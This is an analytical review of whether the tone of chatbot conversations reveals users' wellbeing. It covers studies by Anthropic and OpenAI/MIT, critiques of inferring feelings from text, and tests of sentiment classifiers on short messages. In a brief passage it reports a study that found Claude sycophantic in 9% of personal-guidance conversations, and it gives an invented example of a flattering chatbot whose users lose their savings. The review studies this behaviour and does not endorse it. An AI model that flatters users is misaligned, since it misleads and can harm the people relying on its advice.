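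On average, people ended slightly more positively than they began in all four types of conversation: coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice. Anthropic plotted the average changes with 95% confidence intervals, calculated by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the conversations and recalculating the average). The text doesn't give the figures but describes the averages as "modestly positive". Each step on the scale, such as from "neutral" to "positive", is worth 0.5.

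The averages alone would not settle the worry about entrenchment. If 55% of conversations rose by one step and 45% fell by one step, the average change would still be positive, at +0.05, even though users sounded worse in almost half of the conversations. Anthropic therefore examined the whole distribution of changes. It had a single peak near zero, with "no change" the most common result. Rises outweighed falls, giving a slight positive skew, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

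Such a pattern can include many conversations in which the user's tone worsened. In an invented example, if tone did not change in 45% of conversations, rose by one step in 32% and fell by one step in 23%, the average change would be +0.045. Most users would have sounded the same or better at the end, but nearly a quarter would have sounded worse.

Anthropic concluded that clear negative spirals were absent and that Claude "generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns". The first conclusion is well supported for ordinary conversations, because frequent, steep falls in tone would have widened the distribution or given it a second peak. Rare spirals would not be visible on a chart. If one conversation in a thousand had spiralled downwards, a sample of 50,000 would have contained only 50 of them. The second conclusion is less well supported, because a user's tone can stay level while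 a harmful belief grows firmer. Anthropic did not examine whether Claude reinforced delusions or conspiracy theories, and called this a critical area for separate study.

A handful of enthusiasts who love talking to Claude can't have produced the rise, a common problem with logs, because Anthropic found an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category. The company tested the tone prompt on three public benchmarks, with mixed results, and judged it good enough to compare one part of a conversation with another.

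Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis covers expressed language in single conversations, so it can't show what users felt, whether any benefit lasted, or whether Claude caused the change. The company could not study emotional dependency because it did not follow users over time. It also warned that the results may not carry over to products designed for companionship or therapy, unlike Claude. The researchers told the news site Axios that the findings were preliminary (*How Claude became an emotional support bot*, 2025).

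### OpenAI and MIT's search for emotional cues

Phang and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for particular signs of emotional engagement rather than measuring how positive users sounded. They used 25 prompted classifiers in two tiers. The five in the first tier check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and possible dependence. The other 20 check for narrower cues. User cues include affectionate language, sharing personal problems, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and a preference for the chatbot over friends. Assistant cues include using pet names and claiming to be sentient.

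When the system skips a second-tier classifier because the related first-tier ones all answered "no", it records the cue as absent. For example, if a user writes "you're a great friend" in a chat about tax returns, and no first-tier classifier reacts, the affection never enters the count. With this shortcut, the team ran about 36 million classifications on just over three million conversations, or roughly 12 for each conversation instead of 25. (The "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" in OpenAI's own summary of the study evidently refers to something close to the number of classifications, which is far larger than the number of conversations.)

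Cues can be positive or negative, so a count of them doesn't measure tone. A rise in the count over time would mean that a user was bringing more emotion to ChatGPT, but their mood could be either better or worse.

The team analysed only English conversations. For the detailed work on heavy users, it kept only people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, which reduced the group to about 6,000. The results therefore leave out most people who talk to ChatGPT in another language, including those who switch to their first language when upset.

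In a first analysis of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text in a 28-day trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more cues. They suggest that people who want emotional engagement choose voice in the first place. The comparison is useful partly as a warning that even a large difference in a very large sample can be a poor guide to what a feature itself does.

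The main platform analysis covers only Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk with ChatGPT aloud. The classifiers worked from transcripts, which don't capture tone of voice. Spoken sentences also differ from typed ones, so the rates of each cue may not apply to text chat.

The team compared a random group of voice users with "power users". Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on a given day joined the power user group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. Power users showed every cue more often than the random group, and some cues more than twice as often.

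Even among power users, emotional cues were concentrated in a small minority. For most cues, most of these users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues ranked users separately for each cue, so the person who most often sought support may not be the one who most often used affectionate language.

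This finding limits the argument from scale. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on a small group may not be noticeable in a platform-wide average. If one user in a hundred sounded a full step worse on Anthropic's scale and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.005. A study with a standard error of 0.004 could not reliably detect that drop, even though a large platform might have millions of affected users. Anthropic's sample had hardly more than one conversation per user, so it could not have identified these people at all. A large sample helps only if researchers look for the unusual users within it.

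One way to study tone across many conversations is to follow individual users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares population-level studies of chatbot use to satellite images of a continent, which show forests and cities but not life on the streets. Phang and colleagues looked somewhat more closely. For each power user with at least 14 days of use, they calculated the daily share of conversations that contained a cue and fitted a straight line to see whether it rose or fell. For most users the share stayed flat or fell, but for a small group it rose. Some of the decline may be due to how users were selected, because each entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use and was likely to return to more normal use afterwards.

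The best evidence that the cues reflect more than wording comes from the survey. Among the about 400 respondents who held most of their conversations in English, those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" showed the first-tier signs more often than those who disagreed. They also more often expressed affection, sought support and described the chatbot in human terms. Classifiers that picked up only random phrases would not have produced this pattern.

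The match gives limited support to researchers who rely on logs. It concerns how people regard ChatGPT, and a person can call a chatbot a friend in any mood. The 400 respondents also chose to answer a pop-up on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so they may not be typical of the study's voice users. Phang and colleagues describe the labels as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and do not rely on them for precise accounts of individual conversations.

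The team also says it cannot use the logs to connect a user's behaviour to the chatbot's. When someone's cues became more frequent over three months, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused this or something had happened in the person's life. OpenAI also lacked basic facts that a researcher would want to take into account, such as users' gender and how familiar they were with AI. The team ran its randomised trial partly for these reasons, and regards logs and trials as complementary.

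### Platform studies from 2026

Until 2026, the companies that held the chat logs also chose what to study in them. That spring, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies and run them through its privacy tool. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not stop the groups from publishing unwelcome findings.

One of the three, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, is studying how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic summarised early results from about 250,000 conversations in August 2026, while the lab was still completing its own write-up. Users were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and seemed satisfied when it simply helped. The lab also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment occurred together in much the same patterns as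 in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

If these links hold up, they would strengthen the case for tone, because a measure that rises and falls with the chatbot's behaviour is more informative than one that doesn't. But they don't show which side influences the other, since a cheerful user may make Claude warmer as easily as the reverse. The same model also judged both parties from the same transcript, and a friendly exchange could lead it to label both more favourably.

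Anthropic advises caution with this kind of question. The accuracy figures it published for the tool in 2024 came from labels for conversation topics, and the company says nobody should cite them in support of labels for users' emotional states. It also warns that if a question demands a judgement about every conversation, the tool will produce one even when the conversation contains no basis for it. A question about a user's mood therefore needs an option such as "not applicable". Anthropic removed one of the Oxford lab's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading results.

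Shao and colleagues, the Stanford group in the same programme, labelled 249,834 conversations for features including users' politeness and attitudes towards AI. They found friction, meaning anything that slows a user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations. They considered much of it productive because it led to clarification, refinement or learning. An annoyed message can therefore belong to a conversation that is going well. The group used logs partly because surveys and laboratory studies that focus on successful uses could easily miss such friction.

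The Stanford study also shows that a very large number can be based on very little checking. For each kind of label, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten public conversations. Accuracy started at 56%, and they revised the prompts until it reached 100% on the same conversations. A prompt adjusted to fit ten examples will do well on them. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that is right only 75% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. The group's later test on 10,000 conversations measured whether the labels varied enough to be useful, not whether they were correct.

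The outside groups could not repeat Anthropic's comparison of first and last messages because the data they received were totals for groups of conversations. Shao and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that they could not examine what happens within a conversation.

*Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026), a smaller study, did follow tone over time and, unlike Anthropic's, compared AI help with human help. It examined support channels for VRChat, a virtual-reality social platform. In the channel where an AI bot answered, users' tone moved gradually towards neutral, especially when they had started with extreme emotions. Conversations that began negatively ended closer to neutral (2 on the study's scale) than they did in the channel where other people answered, where the final average was about 1.5. This is consistent with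 the bot calming people down, but the human channel also had larger and longer discussions, so it may have attracted harder problems, and extreme scores tend to become more moderate whoever replies.

Self-reports sometimes support the same conclusion. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who used AI for emotional support kept diaries of how they felt before, during and after their conversations. Most of them, 22 people, reported difficult feelings beforehand that gave way to positive ones. Some said that typing everything out was a relief in itself. This gives some support to the case for tone as evidence, since the diaries and the logs have different weaknesses and both suggest that people often feel better after a conversation than before it. The diaries can't show whether the people who sounded better in Anthropic's logs also felt better.

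Anthropic's next large study of personal conversations looked at the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's tone. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier found Claude sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. This kind of label doesn't require inferring feelings from a user's words, and it identifies behaviour the company can change in training. But it doesn't show how the user was affected. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

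## The case against inferring feelings or effects from tone

Critics of tone analysis raise three objections. A text may not reveal what its writer feels, the chatbot may not have caused a change in tone, and a person's tone can improve when their wellbeing has not. All three apply even if a classifier labels the tone of every message correctly.

### An emotion is a private state

Li and colleagues, who asked the writers of social media posts to label their own emotions, call an emotion a *private state*, meaning an experience inside a person's mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

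1. A reader who labels a message has the words, and perhaps some context, but no access to the writer's emotion.
2. Text often contains no explicit sign of emotion, and the same words can express different emotions.
3. Readers fill the gap with guesses that depend partly on their own background and beliefs.
4. A reader's label therefore shows how the message came across, which may not be what the writer felt.

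"I got a cup of coffee" could go with almost any mood, and "I love morning classes" could express pleasure or annoyance. The argument against inferring feelings from tone applies equally to human readers and language models.

Kleinberg (2020), in *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis*, argues that researchers who study the emotion in a document usually want to learn about its author, and use the text as a convenient proxy. Kleinberg calls outsiders' labels "pseudo ground truth" because nobody knows how well they match the author's emotion. Asking the author is better, although people sometimes write what they think a researcher expects. The strictest test is to put randomly chosen people in a happy or sad mood before they write, then check whether the software can tell the groups apart.

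The argument does not show that tone and feeling are unrelated, because its second premise is qualified by "often", and both papers tried to measure how often by experiment. Li and colleagues also concede that nobody can verify a writer's own label from outside, but if that alone were disqualifying, self-reports would be useless too. The objection is more convincing as a claim about evidence. Writers know things about their moods that readers don't, so researchers have to check whether tone matches feeling.

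### A change can have many causes

Psychotherapy researchers have long had to deal with studies that measure clients before and after treatment, with no untreated group for comparison. According to *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research*, this design can show that clients changed, but the cause may be an outside event or the clients' natural development. Some researchers consider such results uninterpretable. A comparison of users' first and last messages has the same design, so the same argument applies:

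1. A chatbot's effect depends on what would have happened without it.
2. A log contains only what happened with the chatbot that the person used.
3. People's tone can change for other reasons, such as the passing of time.
4. A change of tone in a log therefore does not show that the chatbot caused it.

Signs of harm are as hard to interpret as signs of benefit. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to it because of the isolation, or both. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) has the same difficulty because it compared people's chatbot use with their well-being at one point in time. It recommends randomly assigning people to use chatbots for companionship or for something else.

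A chatbot can have a harmful effect even when users' tone becomes more positive. Suppose upset people's tone normally rises by 0.10 in half an hour, on the scale from −1 to +1. If users' tone rises by only 0.05 during a half-hour conversation, the chatbot may have slowed their recovery.

Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot, which also answers the objection, but only for the difference between the versions. The psychodrama review describes measuring the same person many times during treatment, so that each client serves as their own comparison. A chatbot company could similarly switch a feature on and off repeatedly and check whether a user's tone changes each time.

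### Sounding better is not being better off

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, argue that the main test of AI should be whether it improves people's lives. They draw on an account of well-being with six parts: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, social relationships and financial security. Applied to tone, the argument is:

1. Being better off depends on many things besides mood.
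2. An improvement in mood can come with a loss elsewhere. For example, a chatbot companion may relieve loneliness for a while but leave the user less independent.
3. Tone reflects mood at best, and only at the time of writing.
4. A more positive tone therefore does not show that the user is better off.

The user whose sister stopped speaking to them after the wedding is again a useful example. One chatbot might reply that the sister is being childish and doesn't deserve a letter. The user writes "what a relief", and the two never speak again. Another chatbot might say that leaving the wedding early without a word was bound to hurt her. The user writes "ugh, fine" and sends an apology. The first conversation would get the better tone score because the user's reply sounds more positive.

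A tone score can correctly describe the words of a message without showing how the user is doing. Anthropic's prompt classifies a statement of peace at the thought of death as positive, but that statement could come from a hospice patient who has accepted dying or from someone in immediate danger.

Critics also have to explain what they mean by harm. Li, Jiang and Liu note that advice is often supposed to change people, so a change in a user is not in itself evidence of harm. A researcher has to specify a bad outcome and test whether AI use is related to it. Mood also matters. Ruan and colleagues count happiness among the things valuable in themselves, so an hour's relief from distress is a real benefit, though its drawbacks could outweigh it.

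### Answering one objection leaves the others

The best-known large-scale experiment on emotion addressed only one of these objections. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered the Facebook news feeds of nearly 700,000 people. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to write fewer positive posts and more negative ones. Because the experiment had comparison groups, it could show that changing the feed changed what people wrote. But the researchers never asked users about their mood, as the psychologist John Grohol objected in BuzzFeed News. Panger argues that the experiment also failed to settle the larger question behind it, whether Facebook use is bad for people's well-being.

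Three invented cases show that each objection can apply by itself:

- **Only the feeling is in doubt.** A hospital randomly assigns patients awaiting surgery to one of two chatbots, and one group writes more calmly. The chatbot caused the difference, and greater calm would be good for these patients. But they may be copying its soothing phrases while feeling just as frightened.
- **Only the cause is in doubt.** Students sound happier after a month with a chatbot, say they feel happier, and are sleeping and eating better. The month began in the middle of their exams.
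- **Only the benefit is in doubt.** A randomised trial shows that a flattering chatbot makes people feel better about their business plans than a blunt one does. They then lose their savings.

### Why larger samples do not help

A larger sample shrinks *random error* but not *systematic error*, or bias, which pushes results in a consistent direction. If b is the bias, s the standard deviation of individual results and n the number of conversations, then:

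typical error of the average = √(b² + s²/n)

Suppose users' tone does not really change during conversations. In 6% of them, however, the user pastes an angry email near the start, and the classifier mistakes it for the user's own words and scores the opening 0.5 too low. This creates a false average rise of 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the results would look like this:

| Conversations | Standard error | Typical error | Typical 95% interval for the change |
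|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.085 | −0.13 to +0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.030 | +0.022 to +0.038 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.030 | +0.029 to +0.031 |

The smallest study's estimate is imprecise, but its interval includes the correct value, zero. The larger studies' narrower intervals exclude it. A million biased conversations give an estimate about as accurate here as 178 unbiased ones would. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives a similar result for election polls and cites the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's point that bigger datasets make us surer of our mistakes.

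In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found that a survey with about 250,000 responses a week, recruited through Facebook, overestimated the share of American adults with a first Covid vaccination by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In April, it had been no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. The bias came from who answered, but mislabelled text would affect an average in the same way.

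More data can make a misleading relationship look well established. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) simulated increasingly large datasets of Facebook posts and self-reported feelings. The relationship between emotion words and feelings became statistically significant, but in three of six models it ran in the wrong direction. Human judges' ratings did predict how people felt, so the problem was with counting words rather than with using text.

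The sources of bias in tone analysis depend on what the researcher wants to know. Habitual politeness biases estimates of how users feel. Recovery that would have happened anyway biases estimates of what the chatbot caused, and anything that pleases users without helping them biases estimates of whether they are better off. Collecting more messages does not remove these biases.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* describes methods that use a small set of trusted labels to correct a large set of machine labels. Suppose a classifier estimates that users' mood rose by an average of 0.05 across a million conversations. Researchers ask 400 randomly chosen users how their mood changed and find that the classifier overstated the improvement by 0.03 on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.02. If the classifier's errors have a standard deviation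 of 0.4, the standard error of the corrected estimate is also about 0.02, almost all of it from the 400 answers, so the true change could well be zero. Using trusted readers' labels instead of users' answers would correct the classifier's errors about the tone of the words, but would not show how users felt.

### What tone can still show

Researchers who use tone can accept much of this, and Anthropic acknowledges all three limits in its own study. They reply that a crude measure is still useful for less ambitious purposes.

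Tone can still help detect large harms. If a chatbot regularly drove people to despair, many of them would probably write something despairing. A bias of 0.03 would hardly explain a fall of 0.3 in average tone, and the company should investigate such a fall even before it knows the cause. A steady tone is weaker evidence that users are unharmed, because they can become dependent or delusional without their tone changing.

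Tone analysis can also be used to compare versions of a model. Randomly assigning users to versions deals with outside causes, and classifier errors cancel if they are the same for both versions. However, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) warns that errors which differ between groups will bias the result. This can happen when a new version changes how people write. If it ends its replies with "Happy to help!", more users may answer "thanks!!" out of habit, and the classifier will record an improvement in mood even though users feel no better. Bradley and colleagues found that errors in the surveys they studied grew over time, so even the estimated changes were wrong.

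Tone can also help researchers find conversations worth studying. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a user in serious distress, and a classifier flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Only about one in nine flagged conversations would involve serious distress, which is far too few to trust an individual flag. But a researcher looking for distressed users would still find them much more often by contacting flagged users than by contacting users at random. The same approach can identify topics or groups of users that need a proper study. Li, Jiang and Liu caution that searching through subgroups can produce unreliable findings, so researchers should check any pattern on new data.

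The three objections therefore rule out some claims but not others. They don't rule out "Users sound more positive by the end" if the classifier is accurate enough. "Users feel better by the end" also requires evidence that tone matches feeling. "The chatbot made users sound more positive" requires a comparison, but no evidence about feelings. "The chatbot leaves users better off" requires a comparison and a direct measure of how users' lives are going, and a researcher who had both would hardly need the tone scores.

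Even the most modest of these claims depends on how well classifiers read the messages people actually send, including those in a second language. That leaves five points in dispute:

| Point in dispute | Supporters expect | Critics expect | Would change supporters' minds | Would change critics' minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, informal messages | Errors that mostly cancel | Errors that differ between the start and end of a chat | A false rise in chats that people have labelled by hand | Equal errors at the start and end |
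| Non-native English | Similar accuracy for all writers | Plain or blunt wording misread as negative | Lower scores for non-native writers who report the same feelings | No such gap |
| Tone and feeling | Average tone that follows average mood | A weak link that varies between people | Tone that rises while reported mood does not | Tone that reliably predicts reported mood in chat |
| Cause of a rise | A rise due partly to the chatbot | Much the same rise without it | An equal rise in a randomly assigned group with no chatbot | A clearly larger rise with the chatbot |
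| Tone and outcome | Users who sound better and later do better | Replies that please users and harm them | A version that improves tone and worsens lives | Versions that improve tone and, months later, lives |

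## How accurately classifiers read short, informal messages

Anthropic tested the prompt used in its tone study on 1,000 random examples from each of three public collections of labelled text. Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the reference label for 92.4% of IMDB film reviews, 84.1% of single sentences from film reviews, and 67.6% of tweets. Messages to a chatbot are more like tweets than film reviews, so the tweet score is the most relevant.

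### Why the scores fall

In the first two tests, classifiers label text about films as positive or negative, and the tests differ most obviously in the length of that text. A reviewer who writes several paragraphs usually makes the verdict clear more than once, so a classifier can misread one joke and still label the review correctly. When the text is a single sentence, the classifier has no other statement of the verdict to rely on.

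The scoring rule may matter as much as text length. Anthropic's prompt allows the answer "neutral", which neither film test contains, so the company counted every "neutral" as "positive". This affected 116 of the 1,000 full reviews and makes the 92.4% accuracy hard to interpret. If all 116 were really positive, the classifier was right about 91.4% of the other reviews. If 76 of them were really negative, they account for all 76 of its errors, and it was right about every other review. Had Anthropic counted every "neutral" as an error, the score would have been between 80.8% and 88.4%.

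Anthropic does not give the share of "neutral" answers for single sentences, but it was probably higher, since a short sentence often contains no open sign of feeling. If the classifier called a quarter of the sentences neutral and half of those were negative, the rule alone would have lowered accuracy by 12.5 points, most of the classifier's total drop.

Neither film test can measure how often the classifier labels neutral text as emotional. Most chat messages are plain requests, so this error could be common in chat.

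The tweets come from *TweetEval*, a set of seven tests that Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) assembled from earlier competitions. The sentiment test has three labels, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time, instead of 50% with two labels. The tweets average 19 tokens, and Barbieri and colleagues cite the scarcity of context in short texts as one reason sentiment analysis is hard on Twitter. In the original competition, *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017), 48% of the test tweets were neutral, 32% negative and 19% positive.

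Slang seems to have only a small effect on accuracy. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) trained an encoder, BERTweet, on 850 million English tweets. It beat RoBERTa, an encoder of the same size trained on books, news and web pages, by only about 1.5 points on this test. Replacing slang and misspellings with dictionary forms lowered BERTweet's score slightly, from 73.2 to 72.8.

Differing definitions probably explain more. Rosenthal and colleagues asked people to judge the overall sentiment of a tweet, and one of their sample annotations rates "Refugees are facing difficulties" (translated from Arabic) as weakly negative. In its prompt, Anthropic tells the model to ignore the subject matter, so "neutral" would be correct under that prompt but an error in the test. The encoders had an advantage here because they had learned the annotators' habits from tens of thousands of labelled tweets.

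Anthropic reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that most came from differences in how sentiment was defined, not from clear errors. This is plausible, but it weakens the test, because a benchmark that uses another definition of sentiment can't show that Claude applies Anthropic's definition correctly.

Some of the reference labels are also unreliable. At least five people rated each tweet on a five-point scale. Rosenthal and colleagues accepted a label if three raters agreed on it. Otherwise they averaged the ratings and rounded the result, so the reference label for a disputed tweet may be one that few raters chose.

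### The comparison with 73.4%

Anthropic described its 67.6% as approaching the state of the art, which it gave as 73.4%. The two figures almost certainly use different measures. Anthropic's is accuracy, while Barbieri and colleagues score the sentiment test by average recall:

average recall = (recall for positive + recall for negative + recall for neutral) / 3

A program that labels every tweet "neutral" would be correct on 48% of the competition's tweets but have an average recall of only 33%. Rosenthal and colleagues preferred average recall to accuracy for this reason.

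The 73.4% is the score of the encoder built by Nguyen and colleagues. Their paper reports an average recall of 73.2% on the competition's tweets and an accuracy of 71.7%. Measured by accuracy, Claude was about 4 points behind rather than 6. Anthropic's score also has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, because it is based on 1,000 tweets.

Claude's average recall could be quite different from its accuracy. In the table, two imaginary classifiers have the same accuracy on the competition's mix of tweets.

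| | Cautious classifier | Eager classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for positive | 50% | 80% |
| Recall for negative | 52% | 79% |
| Recall for neutral | 85% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| Average recall | 62.3% | 71.3% |

The cautious classifier misses about half of the emotional tweets, and the eager one finds emotion in almost half of the neutral tweets, so they would give very different estimates of how often a chatbot's users express emotion. Claude may be closer to the cautious one, because Anthropic instructed it to answer "neutral" unless there was a clear sign of feeling. But Anthropic published only Claude's overall accuracy, not how often it made each type of error.

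Anthropic does not report how often people and Claude agreed on the sentiment of chat messages. Its three human labellers checked the type of conversation, whether the user wanted a piece of content, and whether Claude pushed back. The company also mentions a manual review of sentiment but gives no figures for it. Its conclusion that Claude is safe to use for tracking shifts within conversations therefore relies on results from film reviews and tweets, and on that manual review.

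### Emotion in customer service chats

Labat and colleagues came closer to testing chatbot messages. They told 179 Dutch-speaking volunteers that they would be chatting with automated customer service agents, but student workers secretly typed the replies, a method called a *Wizard of Oz* experiment. Each volunteer held 12 conversations, producing a collection of 2,148 dialogues called EmoWOZ-CS.

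Every conversation began with a written scenario about a flight, an online order, a travel booking or a telephone or internet service. Half the scenarios were neutral and half unpleasant. The hidden operator had instructions to leave the customer in a positive, neutral or negative state. To annoy the customer, the operator could misunderstand them, refuse to help, or reply ironically or inappropriately.

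About 26% of the volunteers strongly suspected or were certain that they were talking to a person rather than a machine, often because of slow replies or sarcasm. Most volunteers were in their early twenties, all were acting out a problem they did not have, and the experiment took place before the release of ChatGPT. The English version is a translation from Dutch that the researchers' assistants corrected by hand. Still, the messages resemble what people send to chatbots more closely than tweets do, because they are typed, about 12 tokens long, and written mostly by people who thought they were talking to a machine.

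Of the 10,858 customer messages, 49.4% were neutral, even though operators tried to upset people in a third of the conversations. The neutral share is probably larger in ordinary chatbot logs.

To check the labels, three people independently labelled 838 of the messages. The table compares their agreement with the performance of ModernBERT, an encoder that Labat and colleagues trained on the English version. The kappa is Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two labellers.

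| Label | Share of messages | Agreement between people (kappa) | Trained classifier (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 14.5% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Desire | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Neutral | 49.4% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Anger | 7.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Joy | 3.6% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Disappointment | 3.8% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Annoyance | 7.6% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Confusion | 2.0% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fear | 1.2% | 0.27 | 0.00 |

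People agree almost perfectly on whether a message expresses gratitude, because customers nearly always use some form of "thank you". They often disagree about annoyance, which has no standard phrase and is hard to distinguish from anger, disappointment or mere bluntness.

The classifier does well on roughly the same emotions that readers agree on. It fails on others partly because they are rare, as with fear, which gave it few examples to learn from. But annoyance is twice as common as joy, and the classifier's score for annoyance is less than a third of its score for joy. If readers cannot agree on which messages express annoyance, a classifier has no consistent pattern to learn, and a larger model would not fix that.

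ModernBERT's overall accuracy was 73.9%, compared with about 50% for a program that always answered "neutral". On a five-point sentiment scale, its accuracy was 76.1%, but always answering "neutral" would have scored 65%. It did worst at the extremes, with an F1 score of only 0.10 for "very negative" messages, which made up 3.4% of the total and matter most for finding users in distress.

Labat and colleagues also prompted GPT-5 nano to forecast the emotion of a customer's next message using only the two turns before it. The model chose the right emotion only 21% of the time in English and 16% in Dutch, while trained encoders reached about 55% on the same task. The experiment shows that forecasting is difficult, but it does not measure how well a prompted model labels a message it can read.

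### What newer models add

Newer language models have mostly been tested on informal text that is similar to chat messages. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, three people labelled 150 Reddit posts by the writer's attitude to an AI model, and they agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71). A prompted model then reached an F1 score of 0.82 against the majority label, weighted by label frequency. But such posts are easier to classify than a message like "no, shorter", because people write them to express an opinion about a named product.

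Vega Barajas (2026), in *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol*, compared several generations of classifier on 233 Spanish comments by students about their teachers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small prompted model, had a weighted F1 score of 0.92. The larger and newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88, or 0.91 when the prompt included examples. A classifier based on a 2019 encoder scored 0.84. Newer models therefore seem to help, but using the largest one may not. One person labelled all the comments, so the scores measure agreement with that person's labels.

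The classifier based on the 2019 encoder identified only 11 of the 32 neutral comments, whereas "neutral" was one of the labels that ModernBERT, a different encoder, classified best in the customer service chats. The difference is probably largely due to how common the label was in each dataset. Only 14% of the student comments were neutral, compared with half of the customer messages, and a trained classifier learns common labels best. A classifier trained on opinionated text is therefore likely to be weakest on the plain requests that are common in chatbot logs.

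*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) used three mid-2026 models to label 705 messages from people seeking help in emotional support chats. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same emotion as Claude Opus 4.8 for 69.9% of the messages and as Gemini 3.6 Flash for 67.2%. Counting near-synonyms as matches raised these figures to 80.9% and 75.9%. The same pairs agreed on whether the emotion was positive or negative for 87.5% and 81.8% of the messages. The choice of model therefore affects positive or negative labels less than it affects labels for specific emotions.

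Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can all make the same mistake. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three models and three people labeled the emotion of 1,350 passages. The models were unanimous on 85.2% of them, but their majority label matched the people's majority label on only 58.1% of all passages, and on 65.8% of those where the models were unanimous. A researcher who checked one model against another would have greatly overestimated their accuracy. The passages were prose rather than chat messages, so the size of the gap may differ in chat, but nothing about chat makes shared mistakes less likely.

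Human readers may still have an advantage. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, individual human raters were better than any model tested at identifying the mood shifts participants reported. The pilot covered just seven conversations and three raters, so it is weak evidence.

### Sarcasm, emoji and missing context

Irony detection was among the harder tests in *TweetEval*. RoBERTa had an F1 score of 0.60 for ironic tweets, or 0.62 after extra training on Twitter text. An encoder that Nguyen and colleagues trained entirely on tweets scored 0.75, but people may use irony differently in tweets than in other writing. One sample tweet ends with the hashtag "#not", a hint that chatbot users rarely supply. Current language models are probably much better at detecting irony than these encoders from 2020, but only if the message or its context contains enough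 to reveal it.

Another *TweetEval* test removes the emoji from a tweet and has the classifier predict which of 20 it was. Barbieri and colleagues' best average F1 score was 0.31. The task is hard partly because many emoji, such as hearts of different colours, are nearly interchangeable. But the low score also suggests that an emoji often adds information that the words don't contain, which is lost when software strips emoji before labelling a message.

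Converting an emoji to its name, as Nguyen and colleagues did, records which emoji the user sent but doesn't always capture what it meant. "You deleted my table 😂" becomes a complaint followed by "face with tears of joy". The user may be amused, exasperated or both, and a word list would match "tears" and "joy" even though the user typed neither word.

There is no good way to classify very short messages without context. Nguyen and colleagues excluded tweets of fewer than ten tokens from the training text, so their encoder was never trained on anything as short as "no, shorter". Phang and colleagues gave their model earlier messages as context, but their prompt still allowed it to answer "no" if a message was extremely short and did not contain enough information. This is a sensible way to avoid guessing, but it means that people who express distress in two or three words are more likely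 to go uncounted than people who write paragraphs.

*Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) examined eight language models on four collections of dialogue and found that, even with context, one line can have several valid emotion labels. It therefore counted a model's answer as correct if any human annotator had chosen the same emotion. Even with this wider choice, the models all chose the same emotion only 59% to 69% of the time, depending on the collection. Most of that agreement was on neutral and positive lines, and the rarer emotions remained difficult. Labat and colleagues point out that popular collections of this kind come from television scripts and language-learning materials, where emotions are often more explicit than in a request for help with a refund. Results on real chats could well be worse.

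### How errors affect a tone trajectory

In the customer service chats, the trained English classifier had an F1 score of 0.72 for positive messages and 0.51 for negative ones. A classifier that recognises positive messages more reliably than negative ones can make tone appear to rise during a conversation when it hasn't, because people often say thank you at the end and thanks are easy to recognise.

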